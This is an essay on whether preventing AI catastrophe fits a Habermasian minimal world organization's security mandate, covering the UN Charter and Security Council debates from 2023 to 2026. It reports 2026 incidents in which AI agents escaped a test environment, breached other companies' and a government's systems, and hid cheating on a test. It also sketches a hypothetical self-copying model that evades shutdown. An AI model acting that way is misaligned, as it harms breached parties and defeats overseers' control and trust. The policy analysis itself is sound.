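# Whether preventing AI catastrophe belongs to the peace-and-security mandate of a limited world organization

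## A world organization limited to peace and human rights

A minimal world organization is a global authority that only keeps the peace and protects basic human rights. States or groups of states handle trade, energy, taxation and most other subjects. No such body exists in pure form. The United Nations Security Council comes closest, because it can order sanctions and military force when it finds a threat to international peace. This power is its peace-and-security mandate.

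Advances in artificial intelligence have raised the question of what such a mandate should contain. In an AI catastrophe, AI systems or people using them would kill or disempower vast numbers of people across borders. Preventing one could count as a security task, like preventing nuclear war, or as a matter of policy, like supervising banks. Some people would give the task to a world security body, and others would leave it to national governments. Others would broaden the idea of security to include far more than AI, and some deny that AI safety can be separated from choices about values.

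The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) developed the theory of a minimal world organization in the years after the American-led invasion of Iraq. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* ranks him among the leading social theorists of the period after 1945. His fullest statement of the theory is *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?*, a chapter of his book *The Divided West*. A shorter statement followed in *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?* (2005).

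### Why Habermas rejects a world state

Both texts start from Immanuel Kant's view that lasting peace needs law. Kant reasoned that states should form a world republic, just as individuals escape lawlessness by submitting to a common state. But he then recommended only a voluntary league, whose members renounce aggressive war but stay sovereign and may leave.

Habermas thinks Kant saw only these two options because he was misled by comparing relations between states to a state of nature among individuals. People in a state of nature have nothing to lose except their fear, whereas citizens of existing states would risk their legal freedoms, however imperfect, by weakening the state that guarantees them. Kant also had the centralized French republic in mind, where the people found the state and its constitution in a single act, so a world constitution seemed to require a world state. Habermas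 points to an older liberal tradition in which a constitution only limits and channels powers that already exist. A treaty organization can limit and channel the powers of states in this way without becoming a state itself. His example is the European Union, whose members respect European law even though they control all the police and soldiers.

Habermas also has positive reasons for stopping short of a world state. Kant feared that a global republic would decay into "soulless despotism" and flatten the differences between peoples, and Habermas thinks a federal structure answers only part of that fear. The other difficulty is democracy, because elections and parliaments depend on a solidarity among citizens that nobody can extend at will beyond national borders. Even within those borders, he calls the procedures only halfway democratic. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Crisis of the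 European Union* sums up his earlier position as the view that a world government is neither desirable nor feasible.

The resulting organization lacks two of the defining powers of a state, the power to enlarge its own competences and a monopoly on force. States keep their armies but give the organization the right to decide when to use them, except in urgent self-defence.

### Which subjects go to which level

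Habermas assigns only one organization, a reformed United Nations, to what he calls the supranational level. Its two functions are securing peace and securing human rights, if necessary against a person's own government. Habermas wants reformers to separate these core functions from the UN's many special agencies.

At the transnational level below it, large powers and regional unions on the European model would bargain in permanent conferences. He assigns energy, environmental, financial and economic policy to this level because each involves deciding who gets what. Even the strongest bargainers could no longer resort to war, since the supranational level forbids it. In 2005 he thought that only the United States could act at this level, and he hoped that Europe would gain the capacity to do so. Nation states form a third level and supply the other two with soldiers, money and democratic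 backing.

Habermas also places "technical" questions in the transnational arena. These include disaster prevention, the containment of epidemics, the fight against organized crime, telecommunications and the standardization of measures. Governments can handle them by exchanging information, training one another's officials and agreeing on controls, without having to reach a broad settlement on distribution.

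The short list of supranational tasks follows from an argument about legitimacy. No electorate chooses the world organization, so it has only the looser support of world public opinion. Habermas holds that this weak support is enough if the organization keeps to elementary tasks based on duties not to do harm, which people everywhere already accept. Enforcing settled law leaves less room for choice than making policy, so it needs less democratic backing. A task that called for open political choices would need more support than the organization has. Saramago (2019), in *Jürgen Habermas and the democratization of world politics*, finds a related argument in Habermas's later work that answers to economic, social and ecological problems express particular ideas of the good life, whereas everyone shares an interest in avoiding violence.

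Habermas was not writing about AI, and his remarks on dangerous technology are scattered. He treats weapons of mass destruction as a supranational matter, describing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as an executive organ of the Security Council in its work against the spread of such weapons. (This overstates the agency's tie to the Council, since the agency has its own statute and governing board.) Elsewhere in the same chapter he lists "the risks generated by large-scale technology" among the processes of globalization, alongside epidemics, environmental damage and terrorism, but does not say which level should handle them. *Making Sense of the EU* (2003), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, similarly lists security risks from advanced technologies among the dangers from which single states can no longer protect their citizens.

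Habermas is most explicit in a longer manuscript of the 2005 essay, *A political constitution for the pluralist world society?*, where he writes that the world organization would not carry the burden of reducing global inequality, preserving the ecological balance and containing "collective risks". He argues that these problems "differ in kind" from violations of peace and human rights and belong in transnational negotiation. He does not define collective risks there, but a few pages earlier he writes of the collective dangers that a modern state must avert and names science and technology as a source of risk, so he very probably means to include technological hazards. The 2008 book version keeps the distinction in kind, and CounterPunch's *Habermas on the three tiered model of global governance without world government* (2022) quotes it from there.

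On a literal reading, Habermas would assign an AI-designed weapon to the world organization and an AI accident to transnational negotiators. His reasons don't support this division so neatly. He leaves problems to the transnational level when nobody can solve them by using law and force against an unwilling or incapable state. Global poverty is clearly such a problem. A dangerous AI system may not be, because a government can obey or defy an order to stop training it, just as it can with an order to stop enriching uranium. But a general rule on who may build advanced AI, and with how many chips, would distribute wealth and power among nations, and he usually treats distribution as a transnational subject. Preventing AI catastrophe could therefore belong to either level, depending on the means.

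In the manuscript, Habermas also describes with approval the work of a panel that Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, had appointed to prepare reforms. In December 2004 the panel defined a threat to international security as any event or process that causes death on a large scale, or lessens people's chances in life, and undermines states as the basic units of the international system. An AI catastrophe would easily meet that definition, as would a severe epidemic, which the panel meant to include. Habermas observes that this definition blends security with the fulfilment of social and economic rights, which is in tension with his own wish to keep the list of supranational tasks short.

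### The Security Council under the Charter

The UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization, sets out the Security Council's powers in a few articles. The Council has fifteen members, five of which are permanent and can veto its decisions.

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states give the Security Council primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security, and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. However, Article 2(7) bars the United Nations from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on sanctions and force.

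To use those powers, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace (a term whose legal scope is disputed), a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. Article 42 allows military action by air, sea or land if the Council considers that these measures would be inadequate or have proved so. Habermas regards Article 42 as a decisive advance on the League of Nations, whose council could only recommend coercion. He concedes that states never provided the forces they were supposed to place at the Council's disposal under Article 43, so the Council has to commission or permit willing governments to act for it.

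Suppose a company is training an AI system at a data centre in one country, and neighbouring countries consider the system dangerous. The host government can ordinarily reply that the matter is domestic. If the UN Security Council found a threat to the peace, however, that reply would not block measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council could order states to stop shipping chips to the country, and every UN member would have a duty to comply.

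The Council also protects human rights through its power to respond to threats to the peace. The Charter names human rights among the purposes of the United Nations but gives the Council no separate power to enforce them. According to Habermas, UN bodies came to read "threats to the peace" broadly enough to cover civil war, the collapse of governments and egregious abuses inside a single country. He counts eight cases of economic sanctions and peacekeeping, and five military interventions, that the Council authorized between 1990 and 1994. In the manuscript he adds that the tension between Article 2(7) and Chapter VII has often paralysed the Council during humanitarian disasters. The human rights half of the minimal organization's job therefore already depends on an interpretation that the Council has applied unevenly.

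### Three kinds of AI risk, and questions of value

The dangers at issue come mostly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They fall into three classes according to who does the harm. The scenarios below are hypothetical.

- **Loss of control** means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. A company sets a model to work on designing its successor. The model copies itself to rented servers in several countries and goes on acquiring money and computing power after the company has ordered it to stop, and no one can find all the copies.
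- **AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction** are biological, chemical, nuclear or comparable weapons that people make or use with the help of AI. A small sect downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and follows its step-by-step advice to produce and release a contagious pathogen.
- **Destabilization between powers** means that AI makes war between states more likely. A nuclear-armed government learns that a rival's new system will soon be able to track its missile submarines. It concludes that its deterrent will not last the year, and bombs the rival's data centres.

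The submarine case is the closest to what the drafters of the Charter had in mind, since it ends in one state attacking another. In the pathogen case the attacker is not a state, but people do intend to use a weapon, and Habermas already counted privatized violence among the challenges facing the UN. Loss of control fits least well, because there is no attack and the country where it began may suffer as much as the rest. It is also the closest to the collective risks that Habermas wanted to leave to negotiation, so much of the argument over the mandate depends on this case.

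All three differ from what most people would call questions of value, such as whether a chatbot should tell a teenager that sex before marriage is wrong, or whether it may write jokes about a prophet or say which party has the better immigration policy. Parents, clergy and governments disagree about the answers, and more evidence would not lead most of them to agree. A developer that makes its model decline such questions is also taking a position that some users will resent.

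Countries can live with different answers to these questions. A model can answer questions about religion one way in Riyadh and another way in Amsterdam without putting people in the other city in mortal danger. A contagious pathogen or a self-copying AI system, however, does not stay inside the country whose laws allowed it. Habermas places matters that touch the inner meaning of cultures and world religions outside the world organization's remit, and a chatbot's answers about God would surely be among them. The distinction is not always clear. For instance, how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for new medicines is also a question of value.

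Whether preventing AI catastrophe belongs to a peace-and-security mandate is both a legal and a philosophical question, and the two may have different answers. The legal question is whether today's Security Council has the authority under the current Charter to treat a danger from AI as a threat to the peace and to bind states to act on it. The philosophical question is whether an ideal minimal organization, one that has fairer membership and acts more consistently than the Council, should have that authority. Habermas's theory bears mainly on the philosophical question of what an institution ought to be. *Universalism Renewed* (2009), an article in the *German Law Journal*, reads the theory as a "regulative idea" for people who want to change international law, rather than as an account of existing institutions.

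## The Security Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council has discussed AI in at least five formal meetings and several informal ones since July 2023. It has not passed a resolution on the subject or declared any AI system a threat to the peace. The meetings are still relevant to the legal question because governments used them to say which dangers from AI they regard as matters of peace and security, and whether the Council is the right place to deal with them.

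Each formal meeting took place because one government chose to hold it. The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the presiding country usually holds a "signature event" on a theme it cares about. It circulates a concept note with questions, invites outside experts to brief the Council at the start, and has a minister or head of state chair the meeting. The risks the Council discusses therefore depend a good deal on which country is presiding.

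### From disinformation to loss of control, 2023 to 2025

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, and its Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the Council. According to the UN's official summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, speakers raised all three classes of AI risk. Cleverly warned that AI could upset deterrence between powers and help states and non-state groups seek weapons of mass destruction. Clark said that a system able to help biologists might also help someone build a biological weapon, and that systems can behave chaotically after their release. Zeng said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction.

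Most governments worried instead about false information online, cyberattacks and weapons that choose their own targets, and several praised AI's usefulness to peacekeepers. Guterres gave most weight to existing harms, though he also mentioned malfunctioning systems and AI's interaction with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, and Zeng proposed that the Council consider its own working group. Council members set up something similar more than three years later.

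The United States convened the second meeting on 19 December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. In its concept note, the United States asked how to develop AI responsibly, how to avoid a patchwork of rules and what safeguards military AI needs, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work. The briefers were Guterres, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

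Speakers said less about catastrophe at this meeting. Guterres spoke of algorithms that reportedly already help armies select targets, and of faked recordings that could set off a diplomatic crisis. Li asked for a multilateral research institute. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, LeCun told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk or was even much more dangerous than search engines and textbooks. His claim concerned the systems of 2024, and he also said that AI would at some point surpass human intellectual abilities.

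Loss of control came up again on 24 September 2025, when the Republic of Korea held an open debate, a format in which states outside the Council may also speak, with President Lee Jae Myung presiding. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts it as the Council's third formal meeting on AI. The Korean concept note included a question about how the Council could use its tools and mandates against the most immediate risks of misuse, which was closer to the issue of the mandate than the American questions had been.

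Guterres, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Yejin Choi of Stanford briefed the Council. Bengio said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still did not know how to build systems that always follow instructions. He named loss of human control as a risk relevant to the Council, along with malicious use and the concentration of power. Choi was more concerned that only a few companies build the most advanced models, and called for smaller systems that more people could use.

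The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'* shows that most speakers in the debate that followed returned to war and inequality. Guterres again called for a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that kill without human control. Pakistan's defence minister said that his country's recent conflict with India was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous munitions against another. African leaders warned of digital colonialism. President Lee did compare AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour its keepers, but the American representative dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation.

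Over the same period, governments seeking an agreed text on AI mostly went to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and resolutions are normally recommendations. On 24 December 2024 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI. In committee, 165 states had voted for the text and two against, with Russia the only Council member opposed. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms for a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

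### The meeting of 23 September 2026

Council members met twice on AI in September 2026. The first meeting, on 2 September, was an informal interactive dialogue, a private format with no official record. It covered practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict, according to New York University's Center on International Cooperation, which mentions the meeting in its summary of *Aware but Unwired*, a report on the Council and AI. The summary does not name a convener or briefers, or report an outcome.

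France convened the formal meeting of 23 September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Two months before the meeting, agents built by OpenAI (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. AI had also become far more prominent across the UN. In that session's General Debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

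The four briefers were Bengio, who by then co-chaired the UN's scientific panel, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

France argued that AI should come before the Council because it makes dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This reasoning stays close to what security bodies already do. Governments have long treated chemical and biological weapons as security matters, and AI is relevant because it makes them easier to develop.

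The argument is therefore strong for AI-enabled weapons and weaker for loss of control, which can happen without anyone seeking a weapon. The part about cyberattacks also applies to some loss-of-control cases, since an AI system that escapes its operators may break into computers without being asked to. But a company would need more than a rule against spreading dangerous expertise to know how to keep control of its own model.

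Two of the briefers offered broader reasons. Amodei said that the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it were global risks serious enough to be important questions for the Council, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat that no member could contain alone and "that does not respect the borders we defend", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Both reasons apply to loss of control as well as to weapons. They also apply to a severe epidemic, and Habermas left the containment of epidemics to negotiation among states. Someone who accepts his division of levels would need a further reason to bring AI, but not epidemics, to the Council.

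The briefers' requests were more modest than their warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the requests.

Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies of using warnings as marketing, but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' dangerous behaviour. He rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying that their own choices had produced the race.

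Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another. He added that accountable governments should shape the most important decisions, which laboratories in San Francisco should not make alone.

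Amodei made three proposals. The first was a set of narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was evaluation and verification systems that would let states check whether others are keeping their commitments. The third was common standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, with notification of serious incidents. According to dpa-AFX, these were suggestions for the Council itself. Xinhua presents them as areas for international cooperation in general, which would leave open whether the Council, the Assembly or a separate treaty should cover them.

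Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, hosts openly available AI models, proposed requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that outsiders could learn from an attack. He worried most about the "asymmetry" of powerful AI, which could favour attackers over defenders and leave a handful of companies and countries far ahead of all others. He said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools carried more restrictions. He also warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions about AI.

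All four wanted governments to learn of AI incidents sooner and in more detail. None, in these accounts, asked the Council to impose sanctions or issue binding orders under Chapter VII. Common tests, shared definitions and incident reports resemble the technical cooperation that Habermas placed below the world organization. Amodei's ban on AI-designed biological weapons fits a peace-and-security mandate better, since it rests on a duty that nearly all governments already profess, the duty not to do harm. Licensing is harder to classify because the body that grants licences also decides who may compete.

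Barrot said that AI's capabilities had to develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that governments had to ensure that AI was safe and its makers were transparent. The United States opposed any move toward global governance, Russia wanted each state to set its own controls, and China called for better regulation and cross-border cooperation. The meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

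### The return to armed conflict in November 2026

Two months later the Council's attention had largely returned to war. On 24 November 2026 Latvia held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, chaired by its president, Edgars Rinkēvičs. The briefers were Guterres, Mirjana Spoljaric of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Jenna Russo of the International Peace Institute (a research organization in New York) and Frederick Humphries of Microsoft. VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026) reports that representatives of 85 states took part, and describes concerns that misuse of technology could intensify conflicts, spread false information and endanger civilians. India's ambassador also raised the misuse of AI by terrorists, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

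Guterres highlighted the risks of AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods and an uncontrolled race. The race he meant was the rivalry among companies and states, with its demand for energy and minerals, not AI systems escaping their operators. He still kept part of the September agenda. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

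Latvia had chosen a theme about armed conflict, and most speakers kept to it. Weapons were also in the news because about 100 countries had failed the week before to open negotiations on a treaty on autonomous weapons. The speeches therefore don't show that governments had stopped worrying about loss of control.

At the start of the month, Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, had told reporters that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Her remark does not rule out a Council response to a particular dangerous system or incident.

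On 23 October, in a small institutional change, Latvia and Greece initiated an informal expert group on technology, peace and security within the Council, as Standart's *Русия среща нов противник начело на Съвета за сигурност* reports. The group first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which carries the UN's news report. Because the group is informal, it can inform members but cannot bind them.

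### What the Council has not done

Up to August 2025, the list of Council documents in Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contained two meeting records and one agreed text. The text was a presidential statement of 21 October 2024, drafted by Switzerland, which dealt with science in general and in which the Council pledged to consider scientific advances more systematically. A presidential statement needs the consent of all fifteen members but lacks the force of a Chapter VII decision. An older resolution, 2518 of March 2020, mentions technology only as an aid to peacekeepers.

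Accounts of the 2026 meetings mention no resolution on AI and no finding under Article 39. The Center on International Cooperation's report of 9 September 2026 points the same way, since it treats the bearing of AI on Article 39 as a question that the Council has yet to work out. That is the fourth of five practical gaps that the Center identifies:

- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
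- It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- It has not developed what AI means for determining a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and the monitoring of sanctions.

The new expert group could help with the first gap, but the third and fourth matter more for an AI accident. The Center observes that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and threats its members can recognize, and a model that copies itself across borders may present neither. But the Center's analysis is mainly about AI in conflict, including targeting, disinformation and cyber operations, rather than peacetime accidents.

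The Center does not expect a dedicated Council body or a separate agenda item on AI to close these gaps, because either would require a consensus that the permanent members do not have. It recommends regular briefings, better use of the Council's existing experts, and a clarification of how AI relates to Article 39.

Holding a debate does not provide that clarification. The Council met on AI in 2024 and 2025 under a standing agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough for almost any theme a presidency proposes. Adding a subject to the agenda is a procedural decision that needs nine votes and cannot be vetoed, whereas a finding under Article 39 is a substantive decision that any permanent member can veto.

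A long series of meetings could in principle affect how lawyers read the Charter, because the usual rules for interpreting treaties count later practice as evidence when it shows that the parties agree on a meaning. In 2025, Security Council Report found broad agreement among members that misuse of AI could threaten international peace, but division over what role the Council should have. Russia had said at a Council meeting in December 2024 that the Council was the wrong place to consider AI.

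## The case that preventing AI catastrophe is a security task

People who want a world security body to prevent AI catastrophe can make one argument that covers all three classes of risk. Amodei and Bengio put parts of it to the Security Council in September 2026. In full it has five steps:

1. People value peace because war kills them and destroys what they live for. A catastrophe that killed as many people would defeat the purpose of keeping the peace, since peace is worthless to the dead.
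2. An AI catastrophe would cross borders, so people would die in countries that had no part in causing it.
3. No state can prevent one alone, because no state controls what companies and governments do elsewhere.
4. People don't need a shared view of the good life to want to prevent one. A monk and a casino owner can both want to avoid dying of an engineered disease.
5. The task therefore belongs to the body that exists to prevent mass killing across borders, which is the minimal world organization.

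Someone could accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth. Those steps also apply to a large asteroid or a natural epidemic, and Habermas left epidemics to negotiation among states. Supporters have to show that whoever brings about an AI catastrophe wrongs the victims, as whoever brings about a war does. They also need evidence for steps 2 and 3, which are claims of fact.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

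Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their restricted environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide that they had cheated on a test. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

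Stanciuc, who gives that count, adds that OpenAI confirmed its agents were involved in an earlier incident at the software library RubyGems in May. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached other organizations' real systems during similar tests, so the behaviour was not limited to one company.

The best-known breach is weak evidence that the danger crosses national borders, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States. An Australian case is more relevant. According to The Indian Express, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. He said this in a brief public statement rather than a technical report, but if he was right, an American company's system accessed a foreign government's files.

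None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or software, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. The agents also never copied themselves away from OpenAI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the model kept running on OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI could therefore still shut the agents down, which a model's operators could not do if it had spread across rented servers. 80,000 Hours has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but even its *'Warning shots' for AI* concedes that the incidents did no significant damage. The organization nonetheless thinks that a global catastrophe could follow within one to ten years.

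In its brief of 21 September 2026, the UN's scientific panel distinguishes ordinary error from misalignment, in which a system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. A system that errs because it lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more competent, but a misaligned system may become more dangerous because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as calling the Hugging Face breach a documented example of misalignment. If the panel is right, the small damage from the breach in 2026 is poor evidence about what more capable agents would do.

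The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It doesn't predict one, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that control will last. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggests that AI safety "may be becoming" a collective security issue and no longer one for companies alone. That is a much more tentative version of the argument's fifth step.

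The evidence that AI can help people carry out attacks is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Criminals already use AI to help with cyberattacks, according to the panel's preliminary report of July 2026, as summarized in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The tests at OpenAI and Anthropic also showed that AI agents can break into real systems without human guidance. On biology, the panel's report says only that people could exploit AI to create threats, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. Amodei warned the Security Council of the same danger but presented no test results there, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports.

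A randomized trial published in 2026 gives some reason for doubt. Novices who could consult chatbots completed a series of virology tasks in a laboratory no more often than novices who had only the internet, although they did somewhat better on some individual tasks. But the participants were beginners using chatbots from mid-2025, so the results don't show what a trained biologist could do with a newer model.

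No state can prevent a catastrophe alone, but it doesn't follow that a world body is needed. The United States has an estimated 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to the panel's report as cited by dpa-AFX. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most of the present danger from new frontier models. It would do less about models that anyone can already download.

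The panel also observes that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good reason to pool incident reports, but Habermas's technical networks could do that without coercive power.

The other 191 members of the United Nations have a different reason to prefer a world body. Under a two-power agreement, Washington and Beijing would decide how much danger everyone else must live with. An Indonesian or a Nigerian might be safer under such an agreement than under none, and still object that nobody asked them. Their objection is that it is wrong to impose a risk on others, and the case for treating AI as a security task needs the same point to distinguish AI from asteroids, which nobody imposes.

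### Thin legitimation and negative duties

The last two steps of the argument depend on Habermas's view that a world organization needs only thin legitimation, the loose support of world public opinion, if it limits itself to enforcing duties not to do harm. In *The Divided West*, he argues that it is enough for people everywhere to share moral outrage at egregious human rights violations and manifest acts of aggression.

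Two negative duties underlie this outrage: not to wage wars of aggression and not to commit crimes against humanity. Habermas considers both "rooted in all cultures". He calls this common basis slender but robust, and thinks it can support the verdicts of international courts and the decisions of the world organization.

Negative duties suit a body with thin support because they leave it less to decide. Governments can all refrain from invading their neighbours at the same time, without working out whose turn it is or who should pay. But people who accept a duty to feed the hungry can still disagree about how much each country owes. This difference leads to Habermas's claim that the same support is too thin a basis for the rules of world trade and finance.

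Habermas also expects the organization to behave rather like a court. He imagines a reformed Security Council that handles only "judiciable" questions, meaning those a court could settle, and does so impartially under the control of the International Criminal Court. He thinks such a body would earn recognition because it would apply principles that democracies have developed and tested over a long time.

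Habermas warns that under this arrangement, dominant interests may impose themselves "under the guise of impartial laws" where citizens lack equal access to decisions. This gives him a reason to want clear duties that leave little room for discretion. The danger extends to AI, where the leading countries and companies could write safety rules that keep others out.

Thin legitimation can therefore support action against AI catastrophe only if somebody breaches a duty that people in all cultures recognize and an impartial body can tell when this has happened. The sect that releases a pathogen plainly meets both conditions, but a company that loses control of its model may meet neither.

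### Whether an accident can breach a negative duty

Unlike an aggressor who invades, a company whose model escapes doesn't intend the harm, and its own staff may be among the victims. Habermas describes the reaction that unites world citizens as a response to "mass criminality", and people don't respond that way to an earthquake, however many it kills.

Misaligned agents make the contrast less sharp. In a passage that Stanciuc quotes, Bengio told the Council that the agents in the 2026 incidents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". Delangue, whose company was breached, described the incident to the Council as an attack. To the victim, then, a loss of control can look much like aggression. But nobody can usefully put software on trial, so a body that judges breaches of duty would have to examine the conduct of the people who built and ran it.

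Supporters of inclusion can reply that those people do wrong earlier, when they expose others to the danger. A man who drives drunk along a crowded street, for example, wrongs the people he passes even if he means no harm and hits no one, because he knowingly endangers them without their agreement. The police may stop him before anyone gets hurt.

A developer that trains a system it has good reason to think it can't control puts people in every country at risk. Most of them have no seat on the developer's board, can't vote in its home state, and have never heard of the training run. The developer also can't easily claim that it didn't know the danger. Bengio told the Council that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. If he is right, a developer whose model escaped by accident would still have chosen to build it despite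 knowing the risk.

On this view, the duty not to impose grave risks on people without their consent is part of the duty not to harm them. If people everywhere recognize it, the same thin legitimation would support its enforcement. The reply also explains why AI might belong with the security body when natural epidemics do not. Nobody imposes a natural epidemic on anyone, whereas a company chooses to train a model. (A virus that escaped from a careless laboratory would fall on the same side of the line as AI.)

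The breach at OpenAI partly supports this way of assigning blame. The panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) go further in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure to align a model, and that it neglects companies' ordinary liability for what they do.

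If Tucker and her or his colleagues are right, the breach had a human wrongdoer, which the reply requires.

The same finding would weaken the claim that no state can prevent such failures alone, since American courts and regulators can punish a careless American company. The more a loss of control resembles ordinary negligence, the clearer it is that somebody breached a duty, and the weaker the case for involving a world organization. Supporters can answer that liability works mostly after the harm is done, and that a company able to compensate the owners of five datasets could not compensate the victims of a global catastrophe.

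A more serious weakness of the reply is that almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Airlines fly over houses whose owners never agreed to it, and governments build nuclear power stations near borders. A duty never to impose risk would forbid ordinary life, so the duty can only forbid excessive risk. Whether a risk is excessive depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what people gain in return. Judging aggression requires no such calculation, because invading a neighbour is never acceptable.

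The difficulty is acute for AI because nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose a training run has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is 800,000 deaths, and most people would surely call the run an outrage. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, fewer than many construction projects cause. Both probabilities are invented, but two honest judges could disagree by that much, and the UN's panel offers no estimate that would settle their disagreement. A world organization that had to choose a probability would be making policy, and thin legitimation cannot support policymaking.

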